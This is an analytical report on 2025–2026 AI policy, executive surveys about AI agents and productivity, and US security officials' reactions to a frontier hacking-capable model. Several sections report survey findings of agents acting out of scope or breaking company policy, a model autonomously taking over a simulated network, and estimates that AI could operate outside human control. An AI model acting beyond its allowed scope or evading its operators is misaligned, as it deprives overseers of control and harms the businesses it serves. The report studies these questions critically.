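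The demonstration also had little to do with loss of control, in which a model does something that nobody wants. The altered models did what people told them to do. A member could leave the room badly frightened of AI without learning anything about whether agents would resist shutdown or speed up AI research. In *The current bottleneck is political will*, the head of a think tank that briefs policymakers complained that policymakers were "still worried about the wrong risks". The writer disclosed an interest in saying so. Misuse by terrorists is a real risk too, and officials can study it with today's models.

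In May, Anthropic executives showed members of the same committee how the company's Mythos model finds weaknesses in software, according to Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026). Few outsiders could see a frontier model at work at the time, but the company had an interest in how members judged both the danger and the product.

### How AI became a party matter

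Members of both parties voiced alarm at these events, but lawmakers who agree that there is a problem may still disagree about what law to pass. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Robin Jacobson and the Schiffs surveyed 129 US state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022. They found that 65% thought it was better to start regulating AI at once than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. But 67% of Democrats wanted formal regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. On police use of AI, 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits.

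Only about 2% of the legislators who received the survey answered it, and they were probably more interested in AI than most. Jacobson and the Schiffs therefore also followed debates over laws in three states to see what legislators did.

In 2019, Idaho lawmakers considered a bill on software that helps decide whether defendants stay in jail before trial. Its sponsors first argued that the software might be racially biased. When a colleague disputed this, they talked instead about transparency, since nobody outside the company that made the software could see how it weighed each factor. They dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias, and the bill passed unanimously. The bail insurance industry, whose business the software threatened, had helped to draft the bill.

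In Illinois, by contrast, bipartisan support weakened. In 2019 both parties supported a law that made employers tell job applicants when AI would assess their video interviews. Two years later some Republicans voted against an amendment that required certain employers to report applicants' race.

In Colorado, a 2021 bill on discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote after industry and civil rights groups took opposite sides. The next year, some Republicans who had opposed it supported limits on facial recognition. No academics had testified on the insurance bill, but six had backed the facial recognition limits.

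The parties tended to divide once a bill became part of an older dispute, such as one over race or the burden of regulation on business. Legislators could then follow party cues without judging the technology. The cases can't show which factor mattered most, because the bills differed in many ways. The Colorado Republicans may have listened to the academics, or they may have found it easier to restrict the police and schools than private insurers. The study covers only bills that became law, so it leaves out any that failed because of party conflict.

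### Private meetings and public statements

Labour and Conservative politicians reacted more similarly to García Martínez's briefings than she had expected. Party seemed to matter less than whether a lawmaker had studied computer science, had worked on a problem such as climate change, or had a child in the technology industry. This is one campaigner's impression of people who had agreed to meet her, but the state debates suggest it could be accurate. ControlAI's statement presented a new problem, relied on experts and didn't specify what the regulation should contain. Jacobson and the Schiffs would expect the parties to agree in those conditions. The same signatories might still disagree over a bill that set licence fees or penalties.

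An automated survey of Congress was less encouraging. An amateur analyst had one language model search the web for every member's statements on AI, and another score the members on how seriously they took AGI, how much they feared a threat to humanity and how much they focused on China. About 20 members, from both parties, clearly took AGI seriously. Those who seemed most worried about humanity's survival were mostly Democrats.

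The scores are rough. The search found nothing substantial for 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress, so the analyst left them out. Those members may have no view, or may prefer to keep it private. The analyst wrote the scoring instructions, checked only some of the results and called the exercise subjective. A different definition of concern about humanity's survival could have raised or lowered members' scores. The scores also cover only what politicians said in public, where party pressure is strongest, so they don't contradict García Martínez's account of private meetings.

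### China as common ground

The scores also showed that members of both parties usually had China in mind when they talked about AI, and that the most conservative members were the most likely to talk only about China. Rivalry with China gave Republicans a reason to discuss the dangers of AI without sounding hostile to business, and Democrats could use it to present safety rules as part of national security. Most members already had a view of China, so they didn't need to understand AI to see why it mattered.

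Members who shared this frame could still disagree about what to do. One might conclude that any restriction on American companies would help China. Tokuda's question at the 2025 hearing suggested a different conclusion, because an AI that escaped control would threaten Americans whether it had been under Chinese or American control. If loss of control is the main danger, building the technology first does not protect against it. A member has a much better reason to race if they think people will probably keep control of AI and worry mainly about how a rival would use it.

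Some politicians used both lines of argument. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, told the same hearing that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released "until we know it's safe", and said he was working on a bill to apply this rule to AGI. That week he and John Moolenaar, a Republican, also introduced a bill to keep Chinese models out of the US government.

In the April 2026 demonstration, researchers showed members both American and foreign models. A week later, Garbarino and Moolenaar opened an inquiry into the security risks of Chinese models, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). The demonstration may not have prompted the inquiry, since the announcement also cited fears that Chinese companies were copying American models' abilities. But an inquiry limited to Chinese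 models could not address the American ones that had answered the same kinds of questions.

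## What business leaders expected from AI agents and what they got, 2025 to 2026

Lawmakers had to judge AI from briefings and demonstrations, but business leaders could also look at its results in their own companies, which ought to be better evidence. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on productivity over the previous three years, but on average the executives forecast a gain over the next three.

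### Small results and larger forecasts

The survey ran from November 2025 to January 2026. Central banks conducted it in three of the countries, and Macquarie University conducted it in Australia. In the US and the UK, staff recruited executives by telephone, checked their identities and did not pay them. These precautions guard against impostors, who can make up as much as 80% of respondents in paid online surveys of hard-to-reach groups.

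Across the four countries, 69% of firms used some form of AI, from 59% in Australia to 78% in the US. The most common use was generating text, at 41%. Most of these figures are weighted toward larger employers, which use AI more. That may be one reason the US government's business survey found only 18% of businesses using AI in December 2025.

The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Of these executives, 28% did not use it at work, 41% used it for up to an hour a week, and 7% used it for more than five hours.

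More than 90% of respondents said AI had not changed how many people their firm employed over the previous three years, and 89% said it had not changed productivity, which the survey defined as sales per employee. The mean productivity gain was 0.29%, which is what would result if 89 firms in 100 saw no change and the other 11 each gained 2.6%.

For the next three years, the executives forecast a mean productivity gain of 1.4%, nearly five times as large, and a 0.7% fall in employment. US executives expected productivity to rise by 2.3%. But 60% of all firms expected no effect on productivity, so the mean gain comes from the forecasts of a minority.

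Yotzov and colleagues trust these forecasts partly because the executives' yearly predictions of sales and employment have matched later results well. In one of their comparisons, however, firms that predicted 10 points more sales growth than others grew only about 5 points more. The executives had also been predicting sales for years but had hardly any experience predicting the effects of AI.

### Why finance chiefs reported more

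A survey of nearly 750 US finance executives, most of whom answered in the same months, seems to contradict these results. On average, the executives credited AI with raising labour productivity by 1.8% in 2025 alone and expected a gain of 3.0% in 2026 (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*). According to Bank of England slides on the four-country survey, results depend on the question, the date, the firms and who answers for them.

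Much of the gap comes from the question the finance chiefs were asked, which was how much AI had raised output per worker. Baslandze and colleagues also asked how much AI had changed revenue and headcount, and subtracted the change in headcount from the change in revenue. If AI raised a firm's revenue by 1% and did not change its headcount, the implied gain is 1%, even if the finance chief believes that each worker gets 3% more done. This method gives a mean gain of 0.6% for 2025, which is closer to what Yotzov and colleagues measured.

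The two headline figures are also different kinds of statistic. "Nine in ten saw no effect" is a share of firms, whereas 1.8% is a mean, which a minority of firms with large gains can raise. The median finance chief reported no gain in 2025.

| | Yotzov and colleagues | Baslandze and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | nearly 6,000 executives in four countries | nearly 750 finance executives in the US |
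| Period | previous three years | 2025 |
| Typical firm | no effect (89% of firms) | no gain (median) |
| Mean gain so far | 0.29% in sales per employee | 1.8% as reported, 0.6% as implied by revenue and headcount |
| Mean gain expected | 1.4% over three years | 3.0% as reported, 1.8% as implied, for 2026 |

The estimates still differ, since 0.6% in one year is about twice 0.29% over three. The mix of firms doesn't seem to explain the gap, because the 0.6% stays the same when Baslandze and colleagues weight their sample to match the US economy. They asked about a long list of specific effects, which may have reminded respondents of small gains that a single broad question would miss.

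The finance chiefs also perceived three times the gain that their own revenue and headcount figures implied. Baslandze and colleagues think revenue probably lags behind real improvements in the work. They point out that the gains executives perceived in 2025 are about as large as those implied for 2026. But the 2026 figures are the same executives' forecasts, so they can't confirm the theory. The finance chiefs may instead have overestimated the benefits, as METR found software developers can.

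### Why expectations survived

Leaders who expect more from AI after three flat years may have good reason. In a May revision of their paper, Baslandze and colleagues describe a "productivity J-curve", in which a firm spends time on experiments and training before it sees the benefits. Computers followed a similar path. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, but US productivity growth sped up in the 1990s.

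But this argument can also excuse a tool that never pays off, unless the leader says in advance when the benefits should appear. KPMG, a consultancy that advises companies on AI, polled 1,400 chief executives in 2026. According to People Matters' *31% flag cyber risks, 28% cite economic uncertainty*, 71% expected returns from AI within one to three years, up from 67% in 2025. Many of those polled in 2026 won't know until 2029 whether they were right.

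Some firms could miss a disappointing result because they don't measure returns well. In a 2026 survey by the consultancy Protiviti, *CFOs Turn to AI to Better Synchronize Finance and Enterprise Priorities*, only 35% of finance organisations called themselves highly or moderately effective at measuring what AI earned them.

Chief executives also answer to boards. Associations Now's *A Path for CEOs on AI* (2026) cites a survey by the consultancy BCG in which 61% of chief executives said their boards were rushing into AI, and a third said their boards overestimated AI's ability to replace human capabilities. In another survey, by the AI software vendor Dataiku, 80% felt their jobs depended on producing clear wins from AI that year. A chief executive in that position might announce an ambitious plan for agents while privately doubting it.

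Competition can have the same effect. If a firm invests in AI along with its rivals and AI disappoints, they all lose some money, but a firm that holds back while its rivals succeed may lose its customers. Leaders can therefore sensibly invest without believing that AI will probably pay off, so a company's AI budget is weaker evidence of their beliefs than it looks.

Vendors' claims may also change beliefs. Baslandze and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Menkhoff, which found that firms revised their beliefs and adopted more AI after receiving information about its potential to raise productivity. Vendors supply a lot of this information, and few executives can check it. Surveys about the pressure on executives also help vendors, because a chief executive who reads that 80% of their peers fear for their jobs may decide to buy an AI product.

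Light personal use is a less convincing explanation for executives' optimism, because US employees used AI about as little and expected a much smaller productivity gain. Executives used it for 1.7 hours a week and expected a gain of 2.3%, while employees used it for 1.8 hours and expected 0.9%. An executive who spends half an hour a week drafting emails with a chatbot does see how fluent it is without seeing what it takes to connect an agent to an old accounting system, but something else must have made executives more optimistic than employees. They may have heard more from vendors and boards, or known more about their firms' plans.

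### Judging agents by the chatbot years

The survey can't separate firms that had used agents from firms that had only used chatbots or older software, so a sceptical board would be making the opposite mistake if it took the 89% figure as proof that agents don't work. Respondents chose from a list of technologies that included text generation, image processing and robotics but not agents. The figure covers three years, starting around the time ChatGPT appeared and ending by January 2026.

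Many firms had also made only limited attempts to use AI. In the finance chiefs' survey, the median small firm planned to spend $12,500 on AI in 2026, and most of small firms' AI spending went on subscriptions, services and training. Such a firm may have learned whether a few chatbot licences help its staff, but not whether an agent could process its orders.

Agents spread during 2026. IBM, which sells AI systems, and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,667 executives between April and June, and 48% said agents were acting across workflows, according to EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions*. The respondents were responsible for AI at their companies, so the figure for all firms is probably lower. Agents were also becoming more capable. OpenAI estimated that agents finished nearly half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, long after executives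 answered the four-country survey.

Agents have improved, so the old results are less informative, but that improvement doesn't show that firms have started to benefit. Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat their survey twice a year, which should eventually show whether the forecasts were right.

### What executives said about agents

Some surveys about agents deserve very little weight. The Next Web's *75% of C-suite leaders say agentic AI lives up to the hype* describes a poll in which three-quarters of the top executives surveyed thought agents deserved their hype or were underrated, and 48% planned to reduce headcount. The poll had only 29 respondents, so the 48% is about 14 people, and all of them were guests at an event whose organiser sells tickets to AI conferences.

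Better surveys suggest modest job cuts. In the May version of their paper, Baslandze and colleagues report that half of the finance executives said AI would replace no roles at their company, while 44% described some replacement. Large firms expected AI to cut headcount by 0.7% in 2026, and smaller firms expected almost no change or slight growth. Scaled up to the US economy, the answers imply about 500,000 fewer jobs (plausibly 260,000 to 740,000), which is less than 0.4% of the total.

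*CEO confidence drops into negative territory* (Peck, 2026) reports KPMG's finding that 89% of US chief executives expected to employ more people in three years' time. This can be consistent with these cuts, because KPMG asked about total headcount, while the academic surveys asked only about the effect of AI. A growing company can add staff overall even if AI reduces the number it needs for the same work.

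The finance chiefs surveyed in Deloitte's *CFOs Face Pressure to Deploy AI Quickly While Managing Risk* (2026) worried most about lawsuits over the use of protected or private content, the top external concern for 43%. This worry applies to chatbots as much as to agents, and it is separate from the question of who pays when an agent sends money to the wrong supplier. Although 96% of respondents were at least somewhat confident in their company's governance of AI, 43% said they could not see well enough which AI tools their company was using.

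AI also rose to the top of some lists of business risks. The Conference Board, a nonprofit business research group, polls the heads of large US companies every quarter. In February, AI and new technology ranked first among risks to their industries, according to its *CEO Confidence Rose Significantly in Q1 2026* (2026). Inc. Arabia's *60 Percent Of CEOs Fear AI More Than War* reported that 60% named AI and new technology, one point more than named geopolitics. Egon Zehnder, a leadership consultancy, also found that 48% of 843 chief executives worldwide considered AI an extremely critical challenge in 2026, up from 37% a year earlier.

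Inc. Arabia traces the worry in February to the commercial dangers of falling behind competitors by investing too little and wasting money by investing too much, rather than to fear of losing control of AI. The Conference Board's *CEO Confidence Tumbled in Q2 2026* (2026) reports that 56% of the chief executives surveyed in May said AI would have only a moderate effect on their industry. In its 2023 poll, Yale had asked a different question, whether AI could destroy humanity, so the May answers can't show whether that fear had faded.

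### Did the summer's incidents change deployment?

The best evidence on how businesses responded to the AI break-ins of summer 2026 comes from two surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) compares organisations that used agents in July and in August. The share that let agents make some changes to live systems without human review, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% to 56%. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

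Respondents may have become more cautious because of the incidents, which fits the timing, but they weren't asked for their reasons. They may also have had trouble with their own agents. In August, 61% of those whose organisations tested AI before release said that, within the past year, an agent or other AI feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers.

VentureBeat also recruited a new, self-selected group of readers and panel members each month. Among people with the final say over AI purchases, the figure dropped from 88% to 61%, so their larger share of the August group of 140 can't explain the fall. However, use of OpenAI's testing tools rose from 31% to 59% between the two surveys. Companies rarely adopt software that fast, so the two groups probably came from rather different organisations, which may explain some of the apparent loss of trust.

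Surveys from September suggest that trouble with agents was common, but their figures differ widely. According to the research firm EMA, 65% of enterprises have seen AI agents act out of scope (Mascellino, 2026). TechRadar's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* reports that in a survey of 685 technology chiefs for Dataiku, 31% had seen an agent break a company policy in a way that affected the business or a customer. Much of the gap could come from the wording, because an agent that opens the wrong folder has acted out of scope without affecting anybody. Dataiku sells software for managing agents, so it benefits from alarming results.

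IBM commissioned a survey of 3,221 executives in Europe, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in mid-September. Market Business News' *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* reports that 80% said an AI incident had reached their board or senior leaders in the previous year. Of those, 40%, or about a third of all respondents, had changed their AI policy in response. The other 60% may have retrained staff or fixed the software instead. The incidents also included data leaks and bad decisions by AI systems, so the survey doesn't show how leaders reacted to agents in particular.

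In July, 58% of chief executives of large US companies named AI and new technology as a major risk, behind cyberattacks at 63%, according to The Conference Board's *CEO Confidence Increased in Q3 2026* (2026). Peck reports that concern about both had risen significantly by early October, but most companies had kept to their spending plans. This fits the VentureBeat results if companies kept buying agents but supervised them more closely. The survey can't confirm that, because The Conference Board asked about spending in general.

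### A board hears that an agent "automates" a job

Suppose a vendor tells a company's board that its agent automates supplier payments with a 95% success rate. The company and its figures are invented. It receives 10,000 invoices a month. A clerk spends six minutes on each, at a cost of $4, and gets 2% of them wrong. A mistake costs $60 on average, including late fees, duplicate payments and the time to fix it. Handling invoices therefore costs the company $4 + 0.02 × $60 = $5.20 each, or $52,000 a month.

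The agent costs 50 cents per invoice. If it is right 95% of the time and nobody checks its work, each invoice costs $0.50 + 0.05 × $60 = $3.50, and the company saves $17,000 a month.

The board needs to know whether the 95% refers to each step or to the whole invoice. An agent might have to read the invoice, match it to an order, check the amount, find the supplier's account and schedule the payment. If it gets each of these five steps right 95% of the time, and mistakes in one step don't affect the others, it will get only about 77% of invoices completely right.

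Suppose the vendor confirms that the figure is for whole invoices. The board then asks which invoices, and learns that the vendor tested the agent on tidy ones that matched an order. About 80% of the company's invoices are like that. The rest have missing order numbers, disputed amounts or new bank details, and the agent handles 60% of those correctly. Its success rate on the company's workload is therefore 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%. Without checks, each invoice now costs $7.70, and the agent costs the company $25,000 a month more than the clerks.

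Checking makes the agent worth having again. Suppose a clerk can check an invoice in a minute and a half, for $1, and catches 90% of the agent's mistakes. Redoing those invoices properly costs $4 each. The total falls to about $2.65 per invoice, roughly half what the company pays now. But people who check work that is usually right may stop looking closely. If they catch only half of the mistakes, the saving disappears:

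| Arrangement | Cost per invoice | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks only | $5.20 | $52,000 |
| Agent, 95% right, no checks | $3.50 | $35,000 |
| Agent, 88% right, no checks | $7.70 | $77,000 |
| Agent, 88% right, clerks catch 90% of mistakes | $2.65 | $26,500 |
| Agent, 88% right, clerks catch 50% of mistakes | $5.34 | $53,400 |

Even in the best case, the agent doesn't replace the clerks. They used to spend 1,000 hours a month on invoices and would still spend about 360 on checking and corrections. If they also answer suppliers' questions and settle disputes, the agent takes over a smaller share of their job.

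An average cost of $60 per mistake can also hide a rare disaster. If the agent acted on a fraudster's email about new bank details and sent $500,000, the loss would exceed a year's savings. The board could limit what the agent can pay and require a person to approve every change of bank details. ITPro's *CIOs and CTOs are making high-stakes decisions with incomplete information* reports an IBM survey of 2,000 technology chiefs, in which organisations averaged 54 agent incidents a year. About nine of those took more than four hours to contain. The board can't calculate an error rate from these figures without knowing how many tasks the agents performed.

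The company also has to be able to stop the agent quickly. Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* found that most organisations would need several business days or longer to pause their use of AI if it went over budget. Without checks, the agent in this example would make about 60 mistakes each working day. If pausing it took as long as a budget pause, say five working days, the mistakes made in that time would cost $18,000.

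The board has to rely on the vendor only for the price, because the company can measure the other figures itself. It can run the agent on last month's invoices, including the messy ones, without letting the agent pay anybody, and compare its decisions with the clerks'. It can then add known mistakes to the agent's output and count how many the checkers find.

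## What US security officials believed in spring 2026

In April 2026 some US security agencies had a chance to test a frontier model themselves before trusting it. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not plan to make generally available because of the model's hacking ability. Instead, the company gave it to organisations that could use it to find weaknesses in important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

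### What Mythos Preview could do

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws unknown to the developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Automated tests had run another faulty line of code, in a video program, five million times without catching the problem. Anthropic reported that the model found nearly all of the flaws without human steering.

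An attacker must also turn a flaw into a working attack. Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that this second skill concerned them most, because Mythos Preview could combine several flaws into a complete attack.

The UK government's testers checked the claim independently. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of its ten attempts, and no earlier model had ever done so. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. But nobody was defending the simulated network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the testers could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended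 target. It also failed a simulation of an attack on an industrial control system. A newer version later passed that test, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

### Why officials took it seriously

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell warned Wall Street leaders about the model at an urgent meeting, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Vice President JD Vance called the heads of several AI companies that month. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* reports that he had grown more concerned after a White House briefing on Mythos.

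Vance had told a summit in Paris the year before that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". On his first day back in office, President Trump had revoked Joe Biden's order on AI safety testing. By early May, however, his staff were considering a formal government review of new models before release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). This went against the administration's stated position, so officials had probably changed their minds about something. It may only have been cyberattacks, since they could take hacking by AI seriously and still dismiss other warnings.

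Security officials could judge Mythos more easily than earlier evidence about AI. They already dealt with software flaws, so they didn't need an opinion on superintelligence to see the danger. The reported flaws could also be checked, because a program's maintainers can confirm that a flaw exists and then fix it. At first, outsiders could check only some of the thousands of flaws. For many of the rest, Anthropic published a digital fingerprint of the details so that it could later prove what it had known.

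A company that holds back a product gives up sales, which also makes its claims about the product more credible. Anthropic gave up less than it seems, however, because it planned to charge Glasswing participants once their free credits ran out, and the announcement was good publicity.

Some officials had evidence from their own systems. The National Security Agency (NSA) had access to Mythos, and its head, General Joshua Rudd, briefed the two leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Government Executive reported. One of them, Mark Warner, told a hearing in June that, according to Rudd, the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. An unnamed official then gave the Associated Press a narrower account, which appears in KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said the model had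 identified certain flaws within hours, but that this did not mean it could have exploited them in that time. Either Warner had conflated finding flaws with exploiting them, which Cheng and colleagues treat as separate skills, or the official was playing down the result.

That month, more than 100 cybersecurity specialists told the government that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at this work but "not uniquely good". They wanted the administration to lift a restriction on the models, so they had a reason to make Mythos sound ordinary. But if they were right, withholding one company's model would give officials less time than they hoped.

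An official could learn from Mythos that an AI agent can do many hours of skilled work alone. But none of this was evidence of loss of control, and it didn't show whether an agent would ever turn against its operators. In the British tests, people told the model to attack and gave it access to the network.

### What the committee saw

In late April, Anthropic and OpenAI gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. The briefings covered the threat to critical infrastructure, such as water systems, and a White House memo accusing China of copying American models.

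Anthropic demonstrated Mythos to the committee's members in May, but the committee's senior Democrat and both leaders of its cybersecurity subcommittee could not attend, according to CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos*. Those who came asked mostly about keeping America's lead in computing power and which agencies were using Mythos. A committee aide said the session had reinforced the urgency of giving federal agencies the most advanced models, which is a reasonable response to a tool that finds flaws before an enemy does.

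### A confidential survey

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran a confidential survey from 30 April to 15 July to find out what officials believed. It sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed responses. According to *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), 87% of respondents worked or had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. This group included retired generals, former under secretaries and former White House staff. The other 13% were outside experts, such as academics and technologists.

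The think tank recruited people through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. It offered each person $150 to answer more than 70 questions, and 16 of them answered in an interview. The Future of Life Institute funded the project as a partner. It had an interest in the answers because it had published a statement in 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. The think tank says its supporters do not determine its conclusions.

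### When they expected advanced AI

The survey defined an "AGI-like" system as one with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. Respondents' median best guess for its arrival was 2032, and 80% expected it by 2035. The median for the step from AGI-like systems to superintelligence was 2038, though twenty respondents said that step would never happen.

For each forecast, respondents gave the dates by which they thought the event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The dates should run from earliest to latest, but 17 people gave them in an impossible order and two more gave them exactly backwards. About one in six respondents therefore misstated their uncertainty, in a group that mostly worked on AI policy. The researchers kept the middle dates, so the medians above are still usable, but the mistakes are a reason not to read much into a difference of a year or two.

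### Whether people would stay in control

Respondents also estimated the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median was 33%, and 87% of respondents put it at 10% or more. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, and they clustered towards the two ends, with few near the median.

Some officials may have been picturing different events. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say the question was about AI "outside human control", while the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, a summary page, adds "with no way to regain it". An agent that evades its operators for an afternoon before they regain control fits only the first description.

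The summary page also states that 33% of respondents expected this to happen, which misreports a probability as a share of respondents. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Tkeshelashvili saying at the launch that respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but at least half of them gave it no more than about a one-in-three chance. Unlike Blumenthal, who misheard other people's forecasts in 2023, the institute misreported its own data.

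Respondents were also divided on whether reliable warning signs would precede an AGI-like system, with 39% confident that they would and 39% sceptical.

Only the 42 people who took an optional cybersecurity section judged whether operators could regain control of an AI system that exceeded its intended scope in cyberspace. None were highly confident, 28% were somewhat confident, and about a quarter were not confident or thought it might be impossible. The largest group, 48%, said it "depends entirely on implementation". Tkeshelashvili and colleagues treat that answer as a lack of confidence, but it could equally be sound engineering judgment. Operators who can cut an agent's network access have a much better chance of regaining control than those whose agent has already copied itself to other people's computers.

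### What the 61% figure compares

The institute highlighted its finding that 61% of those who answered two questions put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. The first question asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10 million people before 2050. Of the respondents, 26% put this at 10% or more, and most chose a lower figure. The second asked how high a risk of catastrophe society should tolerate in exchange for the economic and strategic benefits a country gets from leading in AI. On this question, 35% would accept less than 1%, 26% would accept 5% or more, and 24% were too uncertain to name a limit.

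Only 56 people gave a definite answer to both questions:

| Estimated risk compared with the acceptable limit | Share of the 56 | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| In a higher range | 45% | 25 |
| In the same range | 16% | 9 |
| In a lower range | 39% | 22 |

The 61% who put the risk at or above their own limit may include people who find it acceptable, because respondents chose ranges instead of exact figures. Someone who chose "1% to under 5%" both times might put the risk at 2% and be willing to accept 4%. Only 45% clearly put the risk above their limit, and those 25 people are under a quarter of the full sample. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues nevertheless write in one passage that "most" respondents think the risk exceeds their limit.

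The two questions also don't quite match, because the first covers a catastrophe caused by anyone's AI, while the second concerns the trade-offs of leading in AI. An official might put the risk at 10% mainly because a hostile state could misuse the technology, and conclude that the US should move faster. Misuse by adversaries was among the top three threats for 72% of respondents, compared with 39% for people gradually ceding agency to AI. Asked to weigh speed of development against safety, 38% wanted a balance, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed.

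Most of these officials put the chance of human extinction from AI within 50 years below 1%. A campaigner who opened a briefing with extinction, as García Martínez did in London, would be starting with something most of them thought very unlikely.

### How respondents explained their colleagues' mistakes

When asked what the national security community most misunderstood about AI, survey respondents most often said speed. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Others described colleagues who were only just starting conversations that specialists had been having for years, and who assumed they would have time to react.

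Many respondents blamed a shortage of technical staff, which left officials dependent on the companies whose products they were judging. One thought policymakers were "poorly equipped to separate promotional hype from technical reality". Another warned that companies could use this ignorance to put their profits ahead of the public interest. Cybersecurity Dive highlighted a related complaint that the government has no reliable way to benchmark frontier models and has to trust developers' claims.

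The response to Mythos gives these complaints some support. Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in April. A Trump adviser told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Wiles was there to hear Amodei out and "determine what is bullsh-t". Amodei could explain his company's position better than anyone in government, but he could not independently check it.

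Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was responsible for coordinating cyber policy, but he was not well placed to provide that check either. Frazier (2026), in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*, recounts that Cairncross had told senators he lacked a technical background in the subject. His office had 85 staff. Bessent reportedly pushed harder than Cairncross for an executive order on AI and cyber risk, but Trump withdrew the draft hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly at the urging of his former AI adviser David Sacks. Sacks claimed to speak for the industry and argued that developers were already cooperating. In June Trump signed an order that let developers volunteer their models for vetting.

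The government could do some testing of its own. In May, the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. But officials were fighting over who should be in charge, and the testing announcements disappeared from a government website, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*.

Security agencies also depended on companies for their AI tools. In June the administration ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, and the company complied by switching them off for every customer. The Bulwark's *American Intelligence Is in Crisis. Where’s Congress?*, an opinion piece, says this cut off the NSA's access to Mythos while its analysts were using the model to search classified networks for flaws.

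The two main complaints have opposite remedies. Officials who underestimate AI should believe more of what developers tell them, and officials who rely too much on vendors should believe less. More independent testing would help with both, because officials could use the results to judge which claims to believe.

### The dissenters

Some respondents thought the community was too fearful. One wrote that leaders had "focused too much on the risk" and that this limited innovation. Others considered the systems of mid-2026 too unreliable for security work, because they make things up and people have to check their output in detail. One wanted to keep AI out of national security and intelligence decisions altogether.

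Several officials said AGI was not a useful idea for policy and accused companies of distorting the definition to attract investment. Others said colleagues overestimated AI at some tasks and underestimated it at others. Mythos is consistent with that view, because a model can be excellent at finding flaws in code and still write untrustworthy intelligence reports. People can quickly test whether an attack on software works, but an analyst may not learn for years that a report was wrong.

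It is hard to tell how large these groups were, because Tkeshelashvili and colleagues mostly describe the results in words such as "several" and "a vocal minority". They used language models to help identify themes in the written answers and then read the answers themselves.

### What the sample can show

Sample size can't prevent bias, although the retired general Jack Shanahan and the institute's head, Philip Reiner, write in a foreword that they designed the sample size to avoid a bias in either direction. Finding 1,000 people in the same way would have given the institute a more precise picture of the same unusual group.

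Of the respondents, 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and 55% named technology or technology policy as a main area of expertise. Only 16% named intelligence. People who choose to work on AI probably rate its importance higher than their colleagues do. They also know more about it, so their views may be less typical but better informed. Invitees who were worried about AI may also have been more likely to spend up to 50 minutes answering questions about it.

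If every respondent answered the question about human control, about 97 of them put the chance of losing it at 10% or more. The share of everyone invited who held that view would be about 28% if none of the 239 people who didn't complete the survey held it, and about 96% if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey data aren't enough to narrow the range.

The results are still good evidence that many experienced people close to US security policy took loss of control seriously by mid-2026. This matters because such people write the threat assessments that ministers and members of Congress read. The percentages are not reliable estimates for generals, diplomats or intelligence analysts as a whole.

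The survey also can't show whether Mythos changed anyone's mind, because it opened three weeks after the announcement and had no earlier round. Several respondents wrote that their forecasts had shortened in recent months, but they were relying on memory, and those who answered later had more events to react to. By July, these included the June restrictions and a public warning from the US and four allies that AI would be capable of large-scale cyberattacks within months, neither of which had happened by early May, when others answered.

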